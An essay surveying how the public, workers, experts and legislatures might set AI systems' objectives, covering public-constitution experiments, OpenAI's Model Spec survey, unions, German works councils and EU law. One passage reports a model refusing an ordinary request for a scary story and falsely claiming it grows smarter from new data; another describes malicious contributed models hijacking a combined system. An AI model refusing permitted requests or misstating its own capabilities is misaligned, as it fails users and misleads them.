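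For the last two rows, human raters talked to two models at once and picked the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. An Elo score, a system borrowed from chess, turns these choices into a rating. A gap of 22 points means that the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues treat the two models as equivalent on both measures, although the difference in harmlessness was just large enough to be statistically significant, in favour of the company's constitution. (Their table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but their text discusses it as harmlessness.)

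The public's model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to say how reliably another attempt would produce the same gain.

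On a test of political opinions, the public's model matched Americans' views slightly less well than the Standard model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give opinions more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. If they are right, participants wanted a chatbot that stays out of politics more than one that agrees with them, which a survey of their political opinions would not have revealed.

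Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view. Other results were less welcome. The public's constitution includes a principle favouring the response that is "least scary", and the public's model declined to tell a scary story about death. Another principle favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model claimed that it got smarter as it saw more data, while the Standard model correctly replied that its knowledge was fixed by its training. These principles seem harmless in a list, and participants saw no examples of how a model might behave under them. Huang and colleagues recommend giving future participants such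 examples and time to discuss the statements with one another.

### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by paying other people to design ways for the public to give input on AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company announced the programme in May 2023 and received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten teams, which received $100,000 each. One team built a chatbot that took people through difficult scenarios and summarised their values on cards for them to review. Another, Inclusive.AI, gave people tokens to spread across statements to show how strongly they felt about each one.

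A team called Collective Dialogues developed guidelines for a chatbot with American participants, and every guideline, even those on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Taking part also made people more likely to think the public was capable of guiding AI.

The teams also ran into problems that affect the whole approach. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single survey may not stay accurate for long. Some noticed that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more approving of how models behave. A team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech-recognition software handled Tagalog and other local languages badly. Collective Dialogues found that every session included a few people who strongly opposed any restriction on what an AI assistant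 may answer, and the majority always outvoted them.

OpenAI responded by setting up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its systems and to run pilots with the grantees' prototypes.

### Asking the public for aims and experts for rules

Andrew Konya, a founder of the survey company Remesh, and Kevin Feng, a doctoral student, were involved in that programme and spoke at an OpenAI event about the grants. They later worked together on a method that gives the public and experts different jobs. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on questions about mental health.

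Konya and colleagues argue that a person who rates a chatbot's answers is both expressing what they want and predicting which answer will achieve it. If Alice wants a user in a health crisis to survive, she will pick the answer she thinks will help most, but without medical training she may predict badly. Two people who want the same thing may therefore choose different answers and appear to disagree about values. Konya and colleagues also criticise some principles in Collective Constitutional AI as vague. To apply "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", a model has to decide which qualities are good, which takes that decision away from the public.

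Their solution was to ask the public only for objectives. About 300 Americans discussed the subject online, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that had broad support. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts, and about 300 people voted on the revised versions in a second session. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment of the public, with segments defined by age, religion, party and several other characteristics. For each of three types of mental health question, this produced five to seven outcomes to aim for, five to seven outcomes to avoid, and five to seven values to respect. Support for the final sets was between 96% and 98% overall, and at least 92% in every segment. An earlier process had asked the public to approve a policy on chatbots and mental health, which won 76% support.

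The experts then developed 9 to 27 rules for each type of question, starting partly from drafts by GPT-4. Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over all the objectives. A language model grades how well an answer follows each rule, from 1 for following it to −1 for breaking it, and the answer's score is the weighted average of these grades. If an answer follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5.

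Konya and colleagues compared these scores with experts' own judgements of 65 chatbot answers and found that they agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.84. If the experts considered one answer in line with the objectives and another not, the scores would put the two in the right order about 96% of the time. This suggests that the rules captured what the experts thought the objectives required. The researchers did not test whether the rules would help people in distress, nor did they train a model on the scores, although they propose doing so.

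The process achieved near-unanimous support by looking for objectives that people share but, as Konya and colleagues acknowledge, it has no way to deal with objectives on which people conflict. It is easier to agree that a chatbot should keep people safe than to agree on when it should override someone's wish for privacy. This resembles asking the food charity's volunteers whether they care about both distance and need, then letting someone else decide how much each should count.

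### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's own staff instead used people's answers to find out whether the public agreed with existing rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people that influenced some of the company's changes that February. The larger exercise followed in August 2025, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

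OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts, which its researchers had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt, explained their choices, scored criteria that the researchers had written, and added their own.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had a reasoning model read the document and rank the same responses. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the gaps were mostly in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

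It is hard to know how much of the 80% agreement to credit to the Model Spec. The document leaves room for interpretation, so a different model might have ranked the responses differently. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which may partly explain why its rankings matched those of participants. Because the researchers picked the prompts, participants could not raise subjects the researchers had overlooked.

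The researchers looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to what participants wanted. In one approach, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, drafted changes, and tested whether they improved the match. In another, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach had missed. However, a person cannot read the responses of a much larger crowd.

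The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal review. Some were clarifications, where participants wanted what the Model Spec already intended but had not stated clearly. Others would have changed a principle, and OpenAI warns that it is less likely to accept these when they concern its highest-level rules. It adopted some proposals, deferred others to later work, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, gives these outcomes for the most contested subjects:

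| Proposal | Outcome | OpenAI's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Revised guidelines on political content | Adopted | Participants and the Model Spec had diverged here |
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Declined | It could enable targeted political persuasion on a large scale |
| Erotica for adults | Deferred | Participants had not weighed children's safety or users' emotional reliance |

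OpenAI's explanation is that participants judged single conversations, while the company had to think about millions. One tailored political message may do no harm, but a service that writes them for everyone could be used to manipulate an election. This concern is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in the design, because the researchers could have described the wider risks and asked participants to weigh them. They also did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not confirm that they had understood participants correctly. OpenAI calls the exercise an early experiment, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback it is investing in.

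### Systems built from contributed models

In the exercises so far, members of the public say how a model should behave, and someone else builds it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that different groups should instead train their own small models, reflecting their knowledge and priorities, and that a larger system should combine these models.

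The researchers contacted 236 academics and collected 61 language models. They kept the 32 that performed best and tried 14 existing methods of combining them. Some methods send each question to the most suitable model. In others, several models answer, are given one another's answers and revise their own. Still others merge the numbers inside the models to make a new model.

The best combinations beat Llama 3.1 405B, a model more than twice the size of all 32 combined, by an average of 17% across tests of knowledge, reasoning, safety and following instructions. They did particularly well on tests about cultures and values. In one, a model must identify which values matter in a situation and whether the situation supports or opposes them. The best combination got 77% right, while the large single models got 54% to 56% and always giving the most common answer would have scored about 50%. The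 large models and most of the contributed ones date from around 2024, so the comparison does not show that such a system could compete with the newest commercial models.

The variety of models seems to have mattered as well as the number. When the researchers fixed the number at eight and varied how different the models were, the most diverse sets scored on average 13.8% higher than the least diverse. Contributors also benefited, by the study's measures. In a blind test, 30 outside raters compared the combined system's answers with those of a contributor's own model on subjects that contributors cared about. They preferred the combined system's answer in 70.8% of comparisons and the contributor's model's in 10.9%.

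Open contribution creates a new risk because anyone might contribute a harmful model. When two of eight models were malicious, one method that sends each question to a single model sent most questions to a malicious one, so its accuracy fell by as much as 73%. Methods that drew on all the models lost much less accuracy. A contributor could also submit many copies of one model to take over the methods that pick a single model.

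So far, "participation" in this study has meant that an academic agreed to let the researchers use an already public model. Feng and colleagues assembled and ran every system themselves, and they state that their work "does not implement collective governance." They leave rules about who may contribute, who may deploy the system, and what people may use it for to future work. Because most people cannot train a language model, the researchers also call for tools that would turn feedback in ordinary language into a working component.

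For governance, Feng and colleagues propose combining the contributed models' rankings of the options in a decision, as Lee and colleagues did with their participants' models at the food charity. But the charity trained each model to predict what one person would choose, and that person could check it. A laboratory that contributes a model for solving mathematics problems has not said who should be allowed to use the system, and there is no reason to expect the model's ranking to match the laboratory's opinion.

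Contributors might have more influence because they can leave. Each contribution is a separate model, so its owner could withdraw it or set conditions on its use, and the operator could rebuild the system without it. People who vote on a constitution have no similar contribution to withdraw.

### What these exercises share with the food charity

The food charity and the AI exercises all collect people's priorities, combine them, and put the result in a form a computer can use.

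| Exercise | Elicit | Combine | Encode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Pairwise comparisons and hand-written rules | Borda rule, with a share of votes for each group | A ranking of recipients for each donation |
| Huang and colleagues | Votes on statements, many written by participants | Agreement across opinion groups | Principles for training a model |
| Konya and colleagues | Online discussion and votes | Minimum support overall and in every segment | Expert rules for scoring answers |
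| OpenAI | Rankings of responses, with reasons | Staff and a reasoning model look for shared disagreements | Proposed edits to the Model Spec |
| Feng and colleagues | Models that contributors had already trained | Fourteen technical methods | A system made of several models |

Most of the researchers did not set out to follow the charity's example. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Konya and colleagues cite Lee's study, although both use voting to find priorities that different groups can accept. Feng and colleagues cite it as a model for governance that they have not yet built. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Right to AI* that people should have a right to help govern the AI systems that affect them, and they list Lee's study and Collective Constitutional AI among nine examples of participation. They draw general lessons from the nine, such as involving people early,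 but do not examine whether a method that worked for a charity would work for a language model.

The charity's participants who finished the sessions could check the formula that represented them and choose a different one, which most participants in the other exercises could not do. Konya and colleagues came closest by going back to the public for a vote after experts had revised the objectives, but the public did not vote on the rules. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises, the researchers decided for themselves whether they had understood the participants correctly.

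## The case that a say is worth only the power behind it

Anthropic was free to ignore the 75 principles it got from the public, and OpenAI could have rejected every change to the Model Spec that its survey suggested. Some people think this matters more than how well either company designed its questions. They argue that workers have influenced the aims of workplace technology when they had legal rights, a union and their own experts, and that better surveys cannot replace these. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar argument in *Power and Progress* (2023), which covers a thousand years of technical change. They say new machines made most people better off only where unions, elections or other checks on the powerful directed the gains to them.

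### Unions and computers in Scandinavia

Participatory design, the tradition behind the food charity study, grew out of projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran together in the 1970s, when skilled workers feared that computers would replace them or make their skills worthless (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, *Participatory AI*, 2025).

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started an early and influential project of this kind at the beginning of the decade. Employers were installing computer systems to plan production and track work, and the union had nobody who could evaluate the systems. It turned to the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo, where Kristen Nygaard, co-inventor of the programming language Simula, worked on the project with Olav Terje Bergo.

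The researchers first planned to study the systems, ask union members what they wanted, and write up recommendations, much like a modern consultation. They dropped this plan because another report would not make members any better at arguing with management. Instead, they decided to count as results only what the unions themselves did to gain influence. Metalworkers at several factories formed study groups, examined how the planning systems affected their jobs, and drew up demands. Nygaard and Bergo wrote them a textbook on planning and data processing.

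The project's main legacy was the data agreement, a contract between a union and an employer about computer systems. Local unions signed the first ones, and in 1975 the national confederations of unions and employers signed a general one. Employers had to tell unions about planned systems early, in language non-specialists could follow, and consider the effects on people as well as the cost. Workers could elect a data steward, a representative who specialised in these systems.

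If the courier company's drivers had had such an agreement, their steward could have found out about the weights a, b and c and argued for a higher c before the company installed the program. But the company could still have installed it unchanged.

Researchers on later projects in Sweden and Denmark also noticed that when a local union disliked a system, it could seldom point to a better one, because suppliers designed their products for the managers who bought them. So in 1981 the Nordic graphic workers' unions and a group of Swedish and Danish researchers started a project called UTOPIA to design a system themselves. Newspapers were replacing typesetting and manual page make-up with computers, and the UTOPIA team wanted to design tools that relied on the workers' craft.

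Pelle Ehn, one of the researchers, recounts the project in *Work-Oriented Design of Computer Artifacts* (1988). Written specifications meant little to the graphic workers, so the team built mock-ups of future workstations from cheap materials such as plywood and paper. The workers acted out page layout on the mock-ups and said what was wrong. The team then wrote requirements for page make-up and image processing, and proposals for training and work organisation. A Swedish supplier used some of these in a product called TIPS, and the Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried out the image-processing part.

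TIPS did not succeed commercially. The graphic workers had come closer than the metalworkers to writing an objective, since they helped decide what the tool should be good at, but no newspaper had to buy it. The unions behind UTOPIA also represented only graphic workers. Journalists had an interest in how pages were put together too, and a tool designed around typographers' skills could have left journalists worse off.

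Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued in *The Collective Resource Approach* (1994) that projects like these had little effect on how Scandinavian firms introduced computers. Morten Kyng, who had worked on UTOPIA, disputed this. There is less disagreement that mock-ups and workshops with users became ordinary tools of software design, including in companies where unions had no part in the process. Elmqvist and colleagues think such sessions need to be connected to wider political and organisational processes. They also note that the original projects had strong unions and worker protections behind them, and that workers who had some influence over new technology resisted it less.

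### What a German works council can block

Since 1972, Germany's Works Constitution Act has required employers with a works council to get the council's agreement, not just inform and consult it, before introducing or using technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" broadly. The rule applies to any device that can record what identifiable employees do, even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone. Most workplace software logs who did what, so the rule covers much of it.

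The courier company's dispatch program would qualify because it records where drivers are and how long they have waited. If the drivers were employees with a works council, the company would have to negotiate before switching it on. The two sides would normally sign a works agreement covering, for example, which data the program collects, who can see them, and whether managers can use them to discipline a driver. If the company went ahead without one, the council could ask a labour court to stop it.

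If negotiations fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which the employer pays for. Each side appoints the same number of members, and if they can't agree on a neutral chair, the labour court appoints one. The members vote first without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The committee's ruling takes the place of an agreement and binds both sides, although a court can overturn it if the committee broke the law or exceeded its discretion.

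The council has no absolute veto, since the chair may side with the employer. But the employer cannot decide alone, and it has a reason to compromise because a long dispute delays the software.

This right gives the council much more control over monitoring than over the objective. The right exists to protect employees from surveillance, so a conciliation committee could order the courier company to delete location records after a week, but it would have no obvious basis for raising c from 0.1 to 0.5. If the company was in a hurry, the council might still withhold its agreement on monitoring to get a concession on the weights.

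Other parts of the Act come closer to the objective. The council shares in decisions about when shifts start and end, the principles for setting pay, the general criteria for evaluating staff, and the guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. A 2021 amendment makes clear that the rule on selection guidelines applies even when an AI system draws them up. The council would have a strong claim to help set the courier company's scoring formula if the scores determined bonuses, but a much weaker one if they only determined who got the next job.

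The 2021 amendment also helps councils understand what they are agreeing to. A council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert at the employer's expense without first proving that it needs one.

These rights don't help everyone. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council, and self-employed couriers cannot elect one. The right over monitoring devices also mainly lets councils resist them. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court held that a council could not use this right to make an employer introduce such a device, so workers cannot use it to demand a system they would prefer.

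A case from Hamburg shows how a general-purpose AI model can fall outside the rule. A company let its staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their private accounts, and the works council asked the labour court to make the company block it. The court refused in January 2024 because the company could not see what employees did in their accounts and so was not using ChatGPT to monitor them. OpenAI might hold such data, but the council has rights only against the employer.

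### The Platform Work Directive

Drivers like Ana and Ben often have no works council because the company treats them as self-employed. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), tries to address their employment status and the software that manages them.

If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform must prove otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a guide for businesses, warns that a carefully written self-employment contract will not help much if the app in fact manages the worker. The directive also forbids platforms to leave dismissals to an algorithm. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use and how much each one counts. For the courier company, that would mean disclosing a, b and c, at least roughly.

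Workers' representatives get more detailed information than individual workers, and they get it before the platform starts using a system. The platform must also inform and consult them before it introduces or substantially changes these systems (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice if they need one to form an opinion, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, within reason.

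The platform makes the final decision after consulting workers' representatives. They can give a well-informed opinion against a new weight in the algorithm, but the directive provides no body like a conciliation committee that could overrule the platform. The duty to consult also covers only people with an employment relationship, so a courier may have to be recognized as employed before having any say.

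Member states have been slow to enact even these rights. They had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but Human Rights Watch counted only three that had done so by late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The news site EUobserver also counted Lithuania, for a total of four at the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans.

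In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) name Germany and Denmark among eight countries that had not even published a draft. Both countries have long traditions of worker participation, but these developed around conventional employment. On deadline day, the German labour ministry said that ministers were still coordinating and that a draft would follow soon (dpa-AFX, *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer*, 2026).

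The delay matters because a directive does not usually bind private companies until a country has turned it into national law. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays with a separate directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports unions' warnings that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Workers may therefore still need organised pressure to secure a right long after a parliament has voted for it.

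Older laws have sometimes affected the objective directly. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, it gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The formula in effect had a term for reliability, and the court found that the company could not apply it without considering why a rider was absent. The riders' unions brought the case and got the ranking ruled unlawful, which they could not have done by telling Deliveroo in a survey that riders disliked it.

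### The Quality Jobs Act

The directive's rules on algorithms apply only to platform work, so a warehouse or a hospital can use similar software without following them. The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that would cover employment more widely. The law scholars Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano, writing in the online magazine Social Europe on 30 November 2026, expected it to have a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission had not adopted a proposal by then, but Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped it would in early December.

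No text has been published, so the best guide to its likely content is the consultation that came before it. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted* (2026) reports that the Commission's ideas on algorithmic management centred on transparency in automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring. A right to bargain over an algorithm's objectives would go well beyond that. Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations responded to the first round. After the second closed on 28 September, the two sides could negotiate a joint agreement themselves.

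Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to promote bargaining over the introduction, design and substantial modification of these systems. Unions and employers have traditionally negotiated pay, working time and performance targets. If an employer buys software with rules on these matters built in, the rules look like technical necessities, and the collective agreement no longer describes how people work. A union that hears about the software shortly before installation can comment, but by then the employer has chosen the product.

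They therefore ask for access to independent expertise and for the right to negotiate a system's purposes as well as its effects. Where there is no union, they suggest joint committees of workers and managers. Employers would stay responsible for software they buy, and vendors would also be accountable for faults. In October the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament called for binding minimum standards and ruled out relying on voluntary guidelines, according to their *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs* (2026). Speakers at the conference demanded that employers involve workers when introducing such systems.

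### Participation as a facade

Scholars who share this position also criticise exercises that collect opinions in general. Much of their criticism goes back to Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article about American urban programmes. Arnstein arranged forms of participation on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is on the fourth rung, because officials who have listened to people can still ignore them. Citizens can negotiate with those in charge only from the sixth rung, partnership, upwards. Eric Corbett and colleagues applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI and found, according to Elmqvist and colleagues, that most of it informs or consults people without handing over any control.

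In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi apply this criticism to methods like the food charity's. Their example is software that assigns pupils to state schools. Families rank the schools, and the software tries to place each child in one high on the family's list. Even if it does this perfectly, many children can still end up in bad schools, because the rankings don't change how many good schools there are. Robertson and Salehi warn that collecting preferences can create a "facade of democracy", in which families appear to have a say while officials still decide what the choices are.

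Anthropic's experiment had a similar limit. Participants could vote on whether a chatbot should be kind, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build one or which customers it should sell to.

Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), call the misleading use of such exercises "participation washing". They point out that a lot of participation in AI is simply work. People improve a system when they label images or identify traffic lights to get into a website, often without pay or without knowing it. Human raters of chatbot answers are usually paid, and their judgements directly affect the objective, but they follow the developer's guidelines. Sloane and colleagues contrast participation as work with participation as justice, which requires a lasting relationship and a real share of power.

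Abeba Birhane and colleagues are more hopeful in *Power to the People?* (2022). They think participation can help communities if it continues over time and gives them something of value, but they warn that companies can co-opt it and that it does not replace democratic government. (Iason Gabriel, whose idea of a fair procedure inspired Collective Constitutional AI, is one of the paper's co-authors.)

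One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. It asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading aloud, and collected over 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition software and refused to give them to outside technology companies. Te Hiku Media could set the terms because it owned the data and developers could not easily get similar recordings elsewhere. English speakers have much less leverage, since developers already have enormous amounts of English. Elmqvist and colleagues also object that Birhane and colleagues offer few concrete methods for involving people.

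### When consultation may be enough

Binding rights are slow and expensive to use. In 2023 American screenwriters struck for 148 days before they won a contract that limited the use of AI. A dispute with a works council can delay software for months, and AI developers often release several models in a year. OpenAI, by contrast, could survey a thousand people and adopt some of their suggestions without negotiating with anyone.

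Consultation can also work well when the operator has no strong reason to resist it. The staff at the food charity were glad of the help, and some of the changes that came out of OpenAI's survey only clarified what the company had already meant. A veto would have added nothing in either case. An OECD experiment in three German firms found that consultation could produce designs that protected both productivity and job quality, though works councils took part and managers had legal reasons to listen to them.

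Giving workers power can also harm outsiders. A works council answers to the employees who elect it and has no duty to the job applicants whom the firm's software rejects. A body with a veto may use it to protect its own members, or to keep an old system that treats outsiders worse than the new one would.

Defenders of binding rights can accept most of this. They are concerned with disputes in which the operator would lose something by listening, and people need to have rights before such a dispute begins. A developer that expects to agree with the public most of the time would also give up little by promising to be bound by the public's decisions, except on the questions where it expects to disagree.

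### What this would require of AI developers

Applied to AI developers, this position calls for giving representatives of affected people formal powers rather than another survey. They would need a legal right to see a draft constitution or model specification before training begins, and a court or regulator to enforce it. They would also need experts, chosen by them and paid by the developer, to assess how a written principle would affect a model, since the effect may be small or unexpected. On some questions, the developer would need their consent, through either a veto or seats on the body that decides.

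Few people have proposed all of this for AI developers. In AI governance, the binding levels on Ovadya and colleagues' scale come close, though they do not depend on a union or a statute. Most proposals for codetermination concern large companies in general. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras proposes that companies have two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, and that major decisions require a majority in both. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 bill, the Accountable Capitalism Act, would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue. Rules like these would cover the biggest AI developers, but they would give the seats to the developers' own staff.

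Google's employees have some power over how the company uses AI. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that commitment, and the staff had no contractual or statutory right to prevent this.

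The people who rate and filter material for AI systems have begun to organise too. In 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi, some of whom had worked on content for ChatGPT through an outsourcing firm, voted to form a union. Raters could in principle bargain over the guidelines they apply, which are part of a model's objective, but a developer can move the work to another country.

In December 2023 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, announced a partnership with Microsoft that promised to bring workers' views into the development of AI. Microsoft also agreed not to oppose union organising among workers covered by the arrangement. The unions could advise Microsoft on development but had no power to block a product.

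At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can already elect a majority of the directors. But the trustees choose their own successors, so users, data workers and job applicants have no vote on who the trustees are. Before these groups could vote, someone would have to decide who is eligible. German works councils avoid that problem because their voters are on the employer's payroll. Elmqvist and colleagues, who want to revive the Scandinavian tradition for AI, mostly avoid it too, by concentrating on systems that schools, farms and other communities build on top of large models. They think training the models themselves is too expensive and too large an undertaking for any community.

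## The case for leaving objectives to operators, experts and legislatures

Supporters of both positions so far assume that affected people should help set a system's objective, but disagree about what that requires. Many other people think employers and AI developers should choose what their systems aim at, with specialists advising them and elected legislatures setting the limits. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He still wants democratic control of AI, but through the institutions that democracies already have.

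### Who answers for the harm

Defenders of operator control argue that whoever has to pay for the damage a program causes should choose its objective. Suppose a drivers' panel gets the courier company to raise c, the weight on waiting time. The program now sends some drivers on longer trips, and a tired driver hits a cyclist. The cyclist will sue the company, since the panel has no money and half its members may have left. If the company blames the panel for the weight, and the panel blames the company for not warning it, the cyclist has a harder case.

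*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar danger in government, a "fragmentation trap" in which states add regulators until no one is accountable. A company that shares control with a panel could fall into the same trap, especially if nobody has written down the panel's duties.

But they can be written down in a statute or contract. German works councils share in decisions, but the law makes the employer responsible for carrying out what the two sides agree, so outsiders know whom to sue. Liability also covers only some of the harm. The company may have to compensate the cyclist, but it owes Ben nothing for the jobs he loses under a low c. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when it harms third parties, when they cannot easily avoid the harm, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic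 process. The accountability argument is a good reason to keep one party legally responsible, but a weaker reason to let that party choose alone, because the operator isn't legally responsible for most of what its objective does to people.

### What outsiders do not know

An AI developer has to decide how much chemistry its model will explain. Most people who ask are harmless, but a few might want to make a weapon. *Democratising AI*, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, mentions an AI tool that people could easily repurpose to discover new toxins, though the example concerns who should have access to a tool, not who should set its aims. To set that limit well, the developer needs to know which steps an attacker would find difficult and which are in any textbook. It can't show that information to a thousand survey participants without helping the attacker.

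*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further and calls democratic control of large language models illusory, because building them takes so much technical and organisational effort. It compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can run. That comparison still leaves some room for democratic control, because people can decide whether to use a technology that few of them could operate. In 1978 Austrians voted, by about one percentage point, not to open a nuclear power station already built at Zwentendorf.

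Most replies to the competence argument let the public set the aims and experts choose the means. For AI in public spaces, *The urban right to AI* (2026) would give residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and leave the technical parameters to experts. Bachmann and colleagues accept that a model's architecture, meaning its internal design, is usually too specialised for a public vote. They point out that the choice still affects the model's explainability, bias, accessibility and environmental harm, on which people can have views. Regulators or advocacy groups with technical staff could represent them. Konya's study of mental health questions comes closest to putting this division into practice, since the public voted on objectives and experts wrote the rules.

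On weapons, the public could say how much help for chemistry students it would give up for a given reduction in risk, but it would have to trust the experts' estimate of that risk. Parliaments have the same problem with intelligence agencies, and some let a small committee of members see secret material. A panel with similar access could check an AI developer's reasoning, although its members couldn't fully explain their conclusions to the people they represent.

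The division works badly when people disagree about the numbers. The courier company and all its drivers could agree to "share work fairly" and still disagree about whether c should be 0.1 or 0.5, a seemingly technical choice that decides whether Ana or Ben gets the job. If experts set every number, the public decides little beyond the wording of the goal. The food charity avoided this by having participants choose the trade-offs as well as the factors.

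Operators lack knowledge too, as the charity's staff discovered when they saw their volunteers' priorities. Someone can also be skilled at training a model without knowing what to train it for. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical problem of making an AI system follow certain norms from the problem of choosing those norms. They contrast democratic ways of choosing norms with "epistocratic" ones, which defer to experts on norms. But moral philosophers disagree about nearly all the relevant questions, so a company seeking expert guidance could pick the experts it already agreed with.

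Lee and colleagues themselves accept closed design where a legitimate measure of success already exists. That concession probably covers a lot of software, but it leaves open who decides whether a measure is legitimate. For example, a courier company may consider cost per delivery an obvious measure because it hasn't asked its drivers.

### Whether elected governments already represent everyone

Himmelreich's central argument is that people are entitled to demand democratic control of something when it coerces them, has a pervasive effect on their lives, or organises cooperation across society. States do all three, but in his view an AI system does none of them by itself, because its power comes from the body that uses it, such as a tax office or insurer. He adds that laws and institutions already govern these bodies.

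He then argues that elected institutions should make coarse-grained decisions, such as the performance standard a whole industry must meet. Developers, experts and entrepreneurs should make fine-grained ones, such as which data to train a model on, because democratic procedures require too many resources to use for them. He also doubts that participation is the right remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. If hiring software discriminates, letting more people vote on it may not stop the discrimination. He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

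A company's panel could even make it harder for a legislature to act. Nobody elected the people who contributed to Anthropic's experiment, but a developer that wanted to avoid a new law could cite such a panel as proof that the public had already given its views. Birhane and colleagues make a related point in *Power to the People?*. They warn that participation cannot replace democratic government, because in a democracy people hold rights and decision-makers are accountable to them. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds a similar problem in public agencies, which it says have become very good at documenting what communities want without letting it limit what the agencies do.

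In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue against Himmelreich that legislation leaves too much undecided to make participation redundant. They imagine a law that allows generative AI only if its output carries a watermark. Such a law wouldn't mean that voters had approved of firms replacing translators with AI that watermarks its translations. They also dispute the claim that AI only borrows power from existing institutions. A social media company could not affect so many lives without its algorithms, so it seems to meet Himmelreich's test of pervasive effects.

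Wielinga and Buijsman's other example is that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often adopt algorithms without any decision by elected politicians. They take this as a reason for affected people to have a direct say, but it supports Himmelreich's position equally well, because he wants to close this kind of administrative gap.

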